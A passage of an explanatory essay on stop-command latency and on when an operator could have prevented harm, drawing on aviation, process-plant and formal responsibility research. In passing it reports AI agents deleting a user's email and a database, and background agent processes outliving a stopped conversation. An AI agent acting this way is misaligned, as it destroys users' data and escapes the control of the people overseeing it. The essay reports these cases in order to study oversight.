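Yue's messages show why a stop has three separate times. The command is *sent* when the operator presses the button or sends the message. It is *received* when the controlling software or machine gets it in a form it can act on. The process has *stopped* only when the harmful activity ends. A tick beside a phone message may confirm delivery, but it doesn't show whether the process has stopped.

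A stop command can arrive immediately and still not stop anything. According to tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, the documentation for software that controls small motors, the stop command skips the queue of other instructions, but a motor already moving to a set position still completes the move. Similarly, stopping a conversation with an AI agent may not end the background processes it has started. OpenClaw describes a separate command for ending these processes, so someone who has stopped the conversation should also check whether any are still running.

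Heavy equipment also takes time to respond. An older technical specification from the NRC limits the time between a signal and the safety function it triggers. After a signal of low pressure in a steam line, the reactor must shut down within 3 seconds, but the plant has up to 75 seconds to cut off the feedwater to the steam generators. Both actions are automatic, and an operator pressing a button would not make the same valves close any faster.

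A test of a stop control therefore has to run until the process has stopped. In the Luxembourg car, a test that ended once the computer had received and processed the steering command would have measured about 35 milliseconds, but the wheel took 306. A test of a fuel valve should end when the flow reaches zero, and a test of an email agent when it deletes its last message. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, similarly asks for controls that let people start and complete an intervention quickly.

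The measured delay also depends on when timing starts. Provost and colleagues had previously measured a delay of about 800 milliseconds for steering commands, compared with just over 300 in the newer study. They attribute the difference to their old sensor, which registered a movement only when a magnet on the wheel passed it. A test of a stop control should start timing when the operator begins to give the command, on the device they would really use. It should be run with the system as busy as it would be in an emergency, and repeated often enough to reveal the slow cases. Yue's small inbox had worked for weeks, but by her account it was never large enough to cause the compaction that set off the deletions, so a stop test on it could have missed the conditions in which she needed to stop the system.

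## When is it true that the operator could have prevented the harm?

Yue's messages also show how ambiguous it is to say that an operator "could have" prevented something. The single word "stop" might have halted OpenClaw, so in one sense she could have saved her email from her phone. But she did not know that her longer messages would fail, so in another sense she couldn't. People who say that an operator could have prevented the harm may mean any of four things:

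- *A stop existed.* The system had a control, or the operator had some other action, that can prevent this kind of harm.
- *A stop was physically possible in time.* It would have worked if someone had started it the instant the alarm appeared, so the response window was longer than zero.
- *A person could have completed it in time.* A competent, attentive person could have noticed, understood, decided and acted within the response window with reasonable reliability. A stop that meets this condition is a *feasible abort*. The NRC's sense of "feasible" is looser.
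- *This person could have known to do it.* The operator on duty could have worked out which action would prevent the harm, given their training and what they could see.

Each condition adds a requirement to the ones above it. Arguments about blame often go wrong when someone shows that a stop existed and then assumes that all four conditions held.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. Investigators then examined whether the crew could have glided back to a runway instead.

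The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes tests in an Airbus simulator in which pilots who knew the manoeuvre in advance turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. The investigators discarded five runs because of poor data or simulator faults, which left 15.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
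| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

A return was therefore physically possible. But the NTSB considered an immediate turn unrealistic, because a real crew needs time to recognise how much thrust it has lost and decide what to do. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this. In the one run where a pilot waited that long before heading for runway 13, the landing failed.

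A single run is weak evidence, but a later calculation supports the same conclusion. In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) used the flight recorder data to check every four seconds whether the aircraft could still glide to LaGuardia. If the aircraft moved forward 17.25 feet for every foot it descended, the last path to a runway began 28 seconds after a pilot said "birds". With a ratio of 19 to 1, it began at 36 seconds. If the crew needed 35 seconds, they would have been seven seconds too late at the first ratio and had one second to spare at the second.

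Both limits are rough because the paper gives a wrong position for the aircraft at a decisive moment in each calculation. The last paths also required pilots to fly steep, 45-degree turns accurately. The simulator pilots failed in almost half their attempts even though they lost no time deciding.

Sullenberger also knew less than they did. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he did not know how badly the birds had damaged them. He was following a checklist that Airbus had designed for failures above 20,000 feet, although the aircraft never got much above 3,000. Sullenberger later called a turn to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice" because an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land. It would also have come down in a densely populated area. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best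 chance of survival.

The simulator landings don't prove that the captain chose wrongly. CBS News' *"Miracle on the Hudson" Gets a Second Look* (2010) reported that pilots had repeatedly landed at LaGuardia in the simulator, but explained that he could not have worked out in time that a return would succeed. A return was physically possible, but it was probably not a feasible abort.

### Why blame requires an alternative

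Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. This is the *principle of alternative possibilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out an argument for it that also works for the tank operator:

1. If the operator is blameworthy for letting the tank overflow, the operator ought to have stopped it.
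2. If the operator ought to have stopped it, the operator could have stopped it.
3. Therefore, if the operator is blameworthy for letting the tank overflow, the operator could have stopped it.

The first premise is that people are blameworthy only if they failed to meet a duty. The second is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a principle known as "ought implies can" that philosophers often associate with Kant. It follows that an operator who could not have stopped the overflow is not blameworthy for it. In a related argument, the accused person asks, "What should I have done?" If nobody has a satisfactory answer, blame seems out of place.

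The argument does not show that everyone who could have prevented a harm is blameworthy, since an operator may have made a reasonable mistake. The argument's conclusion also depends on what "could" means. Philosophers distinguish a *general ability* from the ability to do something in the actual circumstances. A good driver stranded in the wilderness without a car has the general ability to drive but can't drive anywhere.

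A trained operator likewise has the general ability to stop the pump, even if the alarm sounds one second before the tank overflows. Some defenders of the principle think it requires only this general ability. On that reading, however, lack of time would never excuse a trained operator.

### Preventability without a clock

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turn the principle into a formal definition. In their games, each participant chooses an action once, and a *play* is a combination of these actions and an outcome. A group is blameworthy for an outcome if both of these are true:

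- The outcome occurred.
- The group had a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome in every possible play, whatever anyone else did.

The main example is a man who left a gun where a small child could reach it, and the child accidentally shot and killed another child. If he had hidden the gun, nobody would have been killed, however events unfolded. Once he left it out, a death was possible but not certain. He is blameworthy because a child died and he could have ruled this out by hiding the gun, even though he never intended the death.

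The tank operator can press the stop button, which prevents a spill, or wait, which leads to one, so the operator is blameworthy whenever the tank overflows. If the pump filled the tank a hundred times faster, in less than a second, the operator would still be blameworthy, because the game doesn't represent time and its list of plays stays the same.

One could add a play in which the operator presses the button but the tank overflows anyway. Pressing would then no longer guarantee success, so the operator would never be blameworthy, even with an hour to respond. The game doesn't include time, so it represents slow-filling and fast-filling tanks the same way.

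The definition also requires the operator's strategy to work whatever other people do. If the operator has to radio a colleague to close the valve by hand, the operator can't guarantee that the colleague will do it, so only the two of them together could have prevented the spill. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, instead assume that the other participants behave as a causal model predicts. They prove that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it under that assumption. On this account, the operator alone could have prevented the spill if the colleague would have closed the valve when asked. This is closer to how people usually talk about accidents.

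### Knowing which action would work

A way to prevent harm is of little use to someone who doesn't know which action it is. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), Naumov and Tao describe a truck whose brakes have failed as it approaches a junction. A driver on the other road sees its flashing lights and can either slow down or speed up. One of these will avoid a collision, but which one depends on the truck's exact speed, which the driver doesn't know. The driver slows down and the vehicles collide.

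Under the earlier definition, the driver is blameworthy because speeding up would have prevented the collision. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to agree, so they require the preventive action to work in every situation that the person could not tell apart from the real one. Speeding up fails this test because it would have caused a collision if the truck had been going faster. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio could have ruled out a faster truck, so it would be blameworthy for the same mistake.

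This requirement excuses Yue for not choosing a different word, if she had no information about which messages would work. But it can also excuse people too easily, such as an operator who doesn't know anything is wrong because they never look at the alarm screen. Asking whether the person *could have known* avoids this problem, because it counts what they would have learned by doing their job properly.

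The requirement is also demanding because the action must work in every situation the person can't rule out. An operator who ignored a method that works 95% of the time would not be blameworthy, because the method might have failed.

### Adding time

In a *timed game*, a controller and its surroundings make moves while clocks run. The controller needs a strategy that works whatever moves its surroundings make and whenever they make them. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, study a version with delayed control, in which an action takes effect some time after the controller chooses it.

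Their example is a box on a conveyor belt that passes a drill, a paint station and a piston, spending 8 to 10 seconds at each. The controller has to push the box off the belt at the piston, and can order a push that takes effect after either 13 or 22 seconds. The box reaches the piston 16 to 20 seconds after arriving at the drill and leaves it after 24 to 30, so it is certain to be there between 20 and 24 seconds. If the controller orders the 22-second push as the box arrives at the drill, the push always works.

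Now suppose the box spends 6 to 10 seconds at each station. Counting from the drill, it might leave the piston after 18 seconds or not arrive until 20, so no push timed from the drill is certain to work. A 13-second push ordered at the paint station can also miss, because the box might leave the piston after 12. The controller still has the same two pushes, but with the extra uncertainty, neither is certain to work.

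Larsen and Zimmermann note that delayed action and delayed perception are equivalent for this purpose. Interface latency likewise includes both the delay before information reaches the operator and the delay before the operator's commands take effect. Larsen and Zimmermann also prove that if any number of commands can be waiting to take effect, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a winning strategy exists. If that number is limited, existing software can solve the problem.

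A controller in these games can choose an action instantly, which a person cannot do. The tank example therefore needs a rule that the operator's command can go out only after the required time has passed. Under this rule, the operator could have prevented the spill only if the response window was at least as long as the required time.

Suppose the operator needs at least 20 seconds to respond. This is a simplification, because the response times used earlier for the tank had no fixed minimum. The table adds a case in which the pump is four times as fast as the original, so the time to harm is 15 seconds, and the alarm and valve take up all of that time.

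| Case | Response window | A stop existed | Physically possible in time | Possible for a person who needs 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tank | 60 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow alarm and valve | 45 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump twice as fast | 30 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump twice as fast, slow alarm and valve | 15 s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pump four times as fast, slow alarm and valve | 0 s | Yes | No | No |

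In the game without a clock, the operator was blameworthy in all five cases. With a minimum required time, the operator could have prevented the spill only in the first three.

### When a delay is a cause

An investigator may also ask what caused the overflow. A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) extend this idea to systems in which timing matters, so that both actions and delays can be causes.

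In their example, two components share a section that only one may occupy at a time, and each stays there for three time units. The first enters after one unit and the second after two, so they overlap. The method identifies four causes: each component's decision to enter and how long each waited first. For instance, if the second component had waited until the first left, they would not have overlapped.

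But-for reasoning can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same harm. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Under the theory of *actual causes*, an investigator can hold some facts as they really were, such as that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Finkbeiner and colleagues adapt this theory to timed systems.

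Suppose the tank operator presses the button 50 seconds after the level passes the alarm mark, and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The flow stops five seconds too late. It would have stopped in time if the operator had acted after 40 seconds, or if the valve had closed in five seconds. Both delays caused the spill, but this doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility between them.

To test whether an operator could have prevented the harm, an investigator should compare the real delay only with delays that a person could achieve. Suppose an operator has 15 seconds to prevent a spill and takes 25. The delay is a but-for cause of the spill, because a ten-second response would have prevented it. But if the operator needs at least 20 seconds to respond, they could not have prevented the spill.

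### Frankfurt's objection

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that people can be responsible even when they have no alternative. In a well-known version of Frankfurt's example, a surgeon called Black has secretly implanted a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him choose the Republican. Jones decides on his own to vote for the Republican, so the device does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, but he still seems responsible for his vote.

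One reply is that the device needs an early sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign already settles his decision, it is doubtful that he is responsible for it. If it does not, he could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's supporters have designed further cases to avoid this dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus.

Most disputes about alarms do not depend on whether Frankfurt is right. In his example, Black's device plays no part in what Jones does, but a short response window directly prevents an operator who tries to stop the pump from succeeding. Frankfurt's argument therefore gives no reason to blame that operator, even if it is correct.

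The argument is more relevant to an operator who sees the alarm and decides to let the tank overflow, unaware that it is already too late to stop it. The lack of time does not influence that decision, just as the device did not influence Jones's. The philosopher John Locke described a similar case, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. The man could have decided to leave, although the locked door would have stopped him, and the operator could have decided to press the button, although the tank would still have overflowed.

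### The operator who did not try

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) says an agent has *passive responsibility* for an outcome if a different strategy would have prevented it, given what happened in the agent's surroundings. In the paper's example, a robot doesn't water a plant on a day without rain, so the plant dies. Some people would still blame an operator for not trying, even if trying would have failed.

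This responsibility is *inexcusable* if the alternative was also at least as good as the action taken at avoiding the outcome, whatever the surroundings did. The agent then can't excuse itself by saying it did not know what would happen.

An operator who ignores the alarm with 60 seconds to spare meets both definitions, because pressing the button would have prevented the spill and could not have made one more likely. If the response window was zero, neither definition applies, because the operator could not have prevented the spill. But as far as the operator knew, pressing the button might have helped. De Giacomo and colleagues also assess the responsibility that an agent *could* incur by choosing a strategy, before anyone knows the outcome. By that standard, ignoring the alarm was a bad choice in both cases.

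It is therefore reasonable to blame this operator for not trying, but not for the spill. The operator failed in their *role responsibility*, the duties that come with the job, and that failure is equally serious whether or not the tank overflowed.

A careful operator may have good reason not to attempt an intervention that can make things worse, so not every decision against trying is a failure of this kind. Pressing the tank's button has no serious drawback, but disconnecting Knight's router would have blocked customers' genuine orders. Turning Flight 1549 back might have saved the aircraft, but it could also have killed people who survived the landing on the river.

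### Tracing the failure to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person can't prevent the harm at the last moment because of something they did earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who becomes violent when drunk and can't stop himself from punching someone. He may still be responsible, because he could have chosen not to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing*, and the idea goes back to Aristotle. It modifies the principle of alternative possibilities so that the alternative can come before the harmful act.

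The usual formulation concerns earlier choices that shaped the person's character or state of mind. For operators, it makes sense to also include choices that changed their situation. An operator who turns off the alarm horn to get some peace, and notices the rising level with five seconds left, can no longer stop the pump in time, but could have left the horn on.

Tracing needs limits, because investigators can link almost any accident to an earlier choice that, if made differently, would have prevented it. Applying the same four conditions to the earlier choice can set those limits. The person must have had a realistic alternative at the time and been able to foresee that their choice could lead to this kind of harm. An operator who turns off a horn can easily foresee missing an alarm. When Crane created the token that the agent later used to delete his database, he did not realise that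 it allowed deletions, so tracing the loss to that choice is harder to justify.

Yue blamed her overconfidence. That is more plausible than blaming her choice of words, since she could have kept the agent away from her real email. But weeks of successful tests had given her some reason to trust the agent.

The earlier choice may also belong to someone other than the operator. A driver who reads while an automated car is in control may be slow to take over, but has done nothing wrong if the rules and the manufacturer allow reading. The people who decided how much warning the driver would get had the earlier chance to prevent the harm.

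### How likely must success have been?

The 20-second minimum gave a clear yes or no for each tank, but real response times vary. With the distribution used earlier, half the responses are too late when the pump is twice as fast, although the table above lists the harm as preventable. When the alarm and valve are slow as well, the table lists the harm as not preventable, but 8% of responses would still be in time.

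The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ability to do otherwise as a matter of degree, with any cutoff being arbitrary. Its examples include threats and mental disorders, which influence people to different degrees. An operator's ability to prevent harm similarly decreases as the time available to respond gets shorter. A yes-or-no answer to whether the operator could have prevented the harm therefore requires a threshold, a minimum probability that a competent, attentive operator would have succeeded.

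| Case | Responses in time | Preventable at a 50% threshold | Preventable at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tank | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Slow alarm and valve | 79% | Yes | No |
| Pump twice as fast | 50% | Just | No |
| Pump twice as fast, slow alarm and valve | 8% | No | No |

Two people could agree on every timing and still disagree about whether the operator of the tank with the slow alarm and valve could have prevented the harm, because they use different thresholds. At a 50% threshold, people will say that operators could have prevented harm that many careful colleagues would also have failed to prevent. If people use a 90% threshold instead, they will excuse some operators who would probably have succeeded. Courts face a similar choice when they ask what a reasonable person would have done.

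The right threshold also depends on what it is used for. HSE's risk reduction factor of 10 amounts to a 90% threshold for the alarm and operator together. That makes sense for a designer, who can add an automatic trip if people are not reliable enough. A lower threshold may be fairer when judging an operator who ignored the alarm, since someone with a 79% chance of preventing the spill gave up a good opportunity.

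Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whose response times to use, and the measured success rate may be uncertain. In the simulator runs for Flight 1549, briefed pilots who turned at once succeeded in eight of 15 attempts. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate for such pilots of about 30% to 75%.

Even when the harm was preventable at a high threshold, a late response does not show that the operator was careless. Suppose 5% of operators ignore the alarm and the rest respond as quickly as in the tank example. With the original tank, about three in five overflows would still happen to operators who were paying attention. With the pump twice as fast, about nine in ten would. Records of when the operator opened the alarm and what they pressed are much better evidence of carelessness than the overflow.

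## How can responsibility be divided once timing is counted?

A tank operator whose job is to stop the pump has role responsibility for stopping it. Causal responsibility depends on whether the operator's action or inaction made a difference to the spill. A change in the equipment can reduce the operator's causal responsibility without changing the job. With the faster pump and the slow alarm and valve, the operator has the same duty, but 92% of responses come too late.

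Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe how such gaps arise. An employer may assign a duty without the authority to carry it out. An operator with full authority may have little effect because of the equipment or chance, yet others may still hold that person fully responsible for the outcome. Several groups of researchers have tried to quantify a person's contribution, and their numbers can differ widely for the same operator.

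### What the operator adds to the alarm

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures how unpredictable the system's actions still are to someone who knows everything the automation detected and recommended. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. If Z is the action finally taken and Y is the automation's information and advice, then:

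human causal responsibility = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action over many occasions, and H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the automation's output, Y, is known. The ratio of H(Z given Y) to H(Z) is 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

The ratio measures how much independent judgement the operator adds. Suppose the tank's alarm is almost never wrong, and the operator presses stop whenever it sounds and at no other time. The ratio is zero, because anyone who knows what the alarm did can predict what the operator did. The plant still needs the operator, since the tank would overflow if nobody pressed the button. An operator who ignored the alarm and pressed the button at random would score 1, so a high score does not show that the operator did good work.

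Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that identifies targets and a human who has some information of their own. They assumed the human combines the two sources perfectly. If the automation was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share of responsibility fell below 20%. If the two were equally good, the share was 40–60% when both were accurate and 60–80% when both were poor. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee the human much influence.

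### The dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) tests the model in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. Because each tank runs empty almost five times a day, an alert is correct 99.975% of the time.

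The operators thought they had a 90% chance of judging correctly on their own whether a tank was empty. But the alert is so reliable that even when an operator believes a tank still holds milk, the tank is empty 99.775% of the time. Flushing a tank that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 because it delays production by 15 minutes. When an operator doubts the alert, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero.

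The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire held this colleague only slightly responsible for the loss. The shift supervisor held the colleague fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. In another incident, an operator doubted a correct alert and went to check. Most of the five approved, although the researchers calculated that this was the wrong choice.

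Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal and compare them to the tendency to blame other people's character for what their circumstances caused. But the critics' objection was reasonable in the case of the ruined milk, because the supervisor had filled that tank only half an hour earlier and a full tank usually lasts four hours. By the study's costs, checking becomes cheaper once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. Reaching that threshold would take evidence roughly 600 times as likely with milk in the tank as without, and the recent filling might be that strong. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask, an option the calculation did not include. The zero reflects a policy that is good over thousands of alerts, but a single alert can be an exception.

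For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) suggests measuring how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time. An action scores 1 if it had the highest expected value and less if a better one was available. In one example, the chance of a real problem is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on what the person can see, and 8% based on both. At 8%, ignoring the warning has the highest expected value, so the person who ignores it scores 1 even though the problem turns out to be real.

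### A model without a clock

The ResQu model leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. In the weapon example, it gives the human the same share of responsibility whether the human must approve the attack or may veto it, although a late response delays the attack under approval and allows it under a veto. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in the laboratory and left the time needed for a decision to future work. Their 2023 paper also leaves decision time to future work, and suggests taking account of how fast a person can absorb information.

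Simply adding late responses to the existing formula would not work. Let Z be whether the pump stops in time, counting only the occasions when the tank's alarm sounds. If the operator always presses the button but takes a varying time to do it, all the remaining uncertainty in Z comes from the operator, so the ratio would be 1 whether 8% or 92% of responses were late.

### Comparing the action with an alternative

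Timing has a clearer place in a measure of blameworthiness by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend it to groups. For one person, it compares how likely the harm was under the action taken with how likely it was under an alternative:

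blameworthiness = (chance of harm with the action taken − chance of harm with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

A negative difference counts as zero, as does a negative extra cost. Whoever makes the judgement chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result is used.

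An operator who ignores the tank's alarm could instead press the button, which has no downside. If nobody presses it, the tank is certain to overflow.

| Case | Chance of a spill if the operator responds | Blameworthiness for ignoring the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original tank | 8% | 0.92 |
| Slow alarm and valve | 21% | 0.79 |
| Pump twice as fast | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both changes | 92% | 0.08 |

An operator who responds as well as they can scores zero in every row, even if the tank overflows. If stopping were expensive, as it was for Knight Capital, all four scores would be lower. An extra cost of half of N would halve them.

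The probabilities can be those the person believed before acting or those they ought to have believed. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who thinks it is safe to drive, a belief nobody would accept as an excuse. The choice matters for the last row of the table. An operator who does not know about the new pump and the slow valve believes that pressing the button has a 92% chance of working. Ignoring the alarm therefore scores 0.92 by the operator's belief, but 0.08 by the true chances. The first score is suited to judging the operator's attitude to the job, and the second to judging what the neglect did to the tank.

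Each score also applies to only one outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can pull a lever when six people are in danger. Five will die whatever happens, but pulling the lever reduces the sixth person's chance of dying from 100% to 20%. Someone who does nothing has a score of 0.8 for the sixth death, before any allowance for cost, and zero for the other five. Likewise, a trader who waits ten minutes too long to disconnect a faulty system is not to blame for the firm's losses before those ten minutes.

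The measure for individuals fails when many people each make little difference. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can say their own restraint would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assess the blameworthiness of the whole group, based on how much it could have reduced the risk and how hard it would have been to coordinate. They then divide that total among the members using the *Shapley value*, a method from the theory of how partners should share a joint profit.

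### Dividing the tank's added risk

Responsibility can be divided in the same way among changes to equipment. The comparison resembles the causal tests of Finkbeiner and colleagues in that the pump speed and the interface latency change while the operator's response times stay the same. Together, the two changes raise the operator's chance of being late from 8% to 92%, an increase of 83 percentage points when calculated before rounding.

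Each change does more damage once the other is in place, so the Shapley value is the average damage each one adds across every possible order of introducing them.

| Order | Added by the faster pump | Added by latency |
|---|---|---|
| Pump first, then latency | 41.7 points | 41.7 points |
| Latency first, then pump | 70.8 points | 12.6 points |

The pump's average is about 56 points and latency's is about 27. The Shapley value gives each change half of the 29 points that appear only when both are present.

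Friedenberg and Halpern defend this method, the Shapley value, as the only rule that satisfies three requirements. The shares must add up to the total, changing the names must not change the shares, and a factor that contributes more to every combination must not get a smaller share.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same method for two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and collide because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. There would still have been a 12% chance that neither stopped, so only the other 88 percentage points are divided between them. The first car gets 64 and the second 24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. Just as the 12% is assigned to neither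 car, the tank's original 8% is assigned to neither change.

Other methods can divide responsibility for the same event differently. A simpler measure counts how many things would have had to change to avoid the failure, and gives each of them a responsibility of 1 divided by that number. In the case where the operator pressed the button after 50 seconds and the valve needed another 15, the flow stopped five seconds too late. Either a faster operator or a faster valve would have been enough, so both get the maximum of 1. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, also consider how large the change would have to be. Each would have had to be five seconds faster, but that is only 10% of the operator's time and 33% of the valve's, so a proportional comparison would point more strongly to the operator. Someone has to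 decide which comparison is fair, and a 10% improvement may be harder for a person than a 33% improvement is for a valve.

### Why a share of risk is not a share of blame

Pumps and valves can't be blamed, so the 56 and 27 points don't yet measure any person's responsibility. The engineer who chose the faster pump may have asked for a check of the alarm settings and received a wrong answer. The valve may be slow because a manager cancelled its maintenance, or because a faster one would damage the pipe. Blame depends on what these people knew, what their duties were and what drawbacks the alternatives would have had. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that courts may also consider how far someone departed from a legal standard, which their measure omits.

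The operator has no share of the 83 points because the calculation assumes the same attentive operator throughout. Suppose the operator of the tank with both changes also ignores the alarm, so a spill is certain. The operator is now a third factor, and the total to divide is 92 points. Averaged over all six orders in which the factors can be added, the operator gets 55 points, the pump 26 and latency 11.

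But pressing the button on that tank would have reduced the chance of a spill by only 8 percentage points. The operator's share is so large because, in most of the orders, the operator at some step ignores the alarm on a better tank, where a response would probably have worked. An investigator who called the operator "60% responsible" would be reporting an average over tanks that no longer existed. The 8 points are a better guide to whether the operator could have prevented this spill.

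### How responsible people feel

People who oversee automation also judge their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this with 274 participants who each watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. A sound signalled a critical situation, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving one, two, four or six available, depending on the group.

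Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the rest, and felt that they had less influence on the crash and understood less. They decided faster and made better choices, because the AI had left them only the right one. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions, so having some choice seemed to matter more than the number of options.

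In the last video the drone crashed whatever people chose, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants with several options still felt more responsible afterwards. They rated their responsibility only once, at the end, so this may be partly because they had made more mistakes in the earlier videos. All groups had the same seven seconds, so the experiment can't show whether people feel less responsible when they have less time.

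Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that this option was a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing could not save the drone. They warn that designers might add such choices to make oversight look genuine. A stop button that can't work in time offers a similar choice, and may leave an operator feeling responsible for harm that nobody in that position could have prevented.

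### The choice of starting point

One objection to the tank calculation is that its result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the original tank with no latency, the pump accounts for 56 points. But suppose the slow alarm and valve had been there for years when the owner bought the faster pump. The natural baseline is then a 21% chance of being late, and the pump accounts for the whole 71-point increase. Someone defending the pump could reply that the plant should never have had such a slow valve. The dispute would then be about what condition the plant should have been in, and no formula can settle that.

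The division also depends on the route from the baseline to the final state. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of formal methods, describes a version of the Shapley value for quantities that can change gradually. This version increases all the quantities together in small steps and adds up what each contributes. For the tank, it attributes 52.5 points to the pump and 30.9 to latency. According to the survey, the right route depends on the case, for example on how the changes could be made in practice.

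Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, add the choice of whether to assume that the rest of the system would have helped to avoid the failure or worked against it. A faster valve could have saved the tank only if the operator would have responded, so its speed made no difference if the operator was asleep.

These choices do not make the division arbitrary. Measured from the original tank, the faster pump adds at least as much risk as latency whichever change is counted first, and more on average. An investigator can report that the pump added between 42 and 71 points and latency between 13 and 42, and state the baseline. A sensible baseline is the last version of the plant that someone checked and approved, because the people who changed it afterwards had a duty to consider the effect. Comparing shares between accidents is harder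 to justify. The 2021 text of *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* restricts comparisons of its own values to a single model.

### Who answers for the parts?

Dividing responsibility can also leave nobody to answer for the harm. The pump's buyer blames the valve, the valve's maker blames the pump, and the operator blames both. Douer and Meyer worry about the opposite result, in which the operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for the whole system. Both can happen when investigators have assigned each component a share of responsibility but have no record of who was in charge of it.

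Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher Cooper, who thought that some collective responsibility can't be divided. Cooper compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from any one of them. The tank's 29 shared points are similar, since neither change produces them alone, so splitting them equally is a convention. But a plant can assign someone to check how changes work together, and that person can be held responsible for all 29.

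*Joint and several liability* protects victims while the responsible parties argue. An injured person can recover the full damages from any one of those parties, who must then try to get the others to pay their part. Friedenberg and Halpern interpret this as a rule about who pays, not as a finding that each party is fully to blame. Similarly, an employer can have a duty to explain the whole accident even if its engineers, suppliers and operators each contributed only part of the risk. The operator can also have a duty to explain what they saw and did after the alarm, even if they could not have stopped the spill.

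## How do investigators and courts judge an operator who had seconds?

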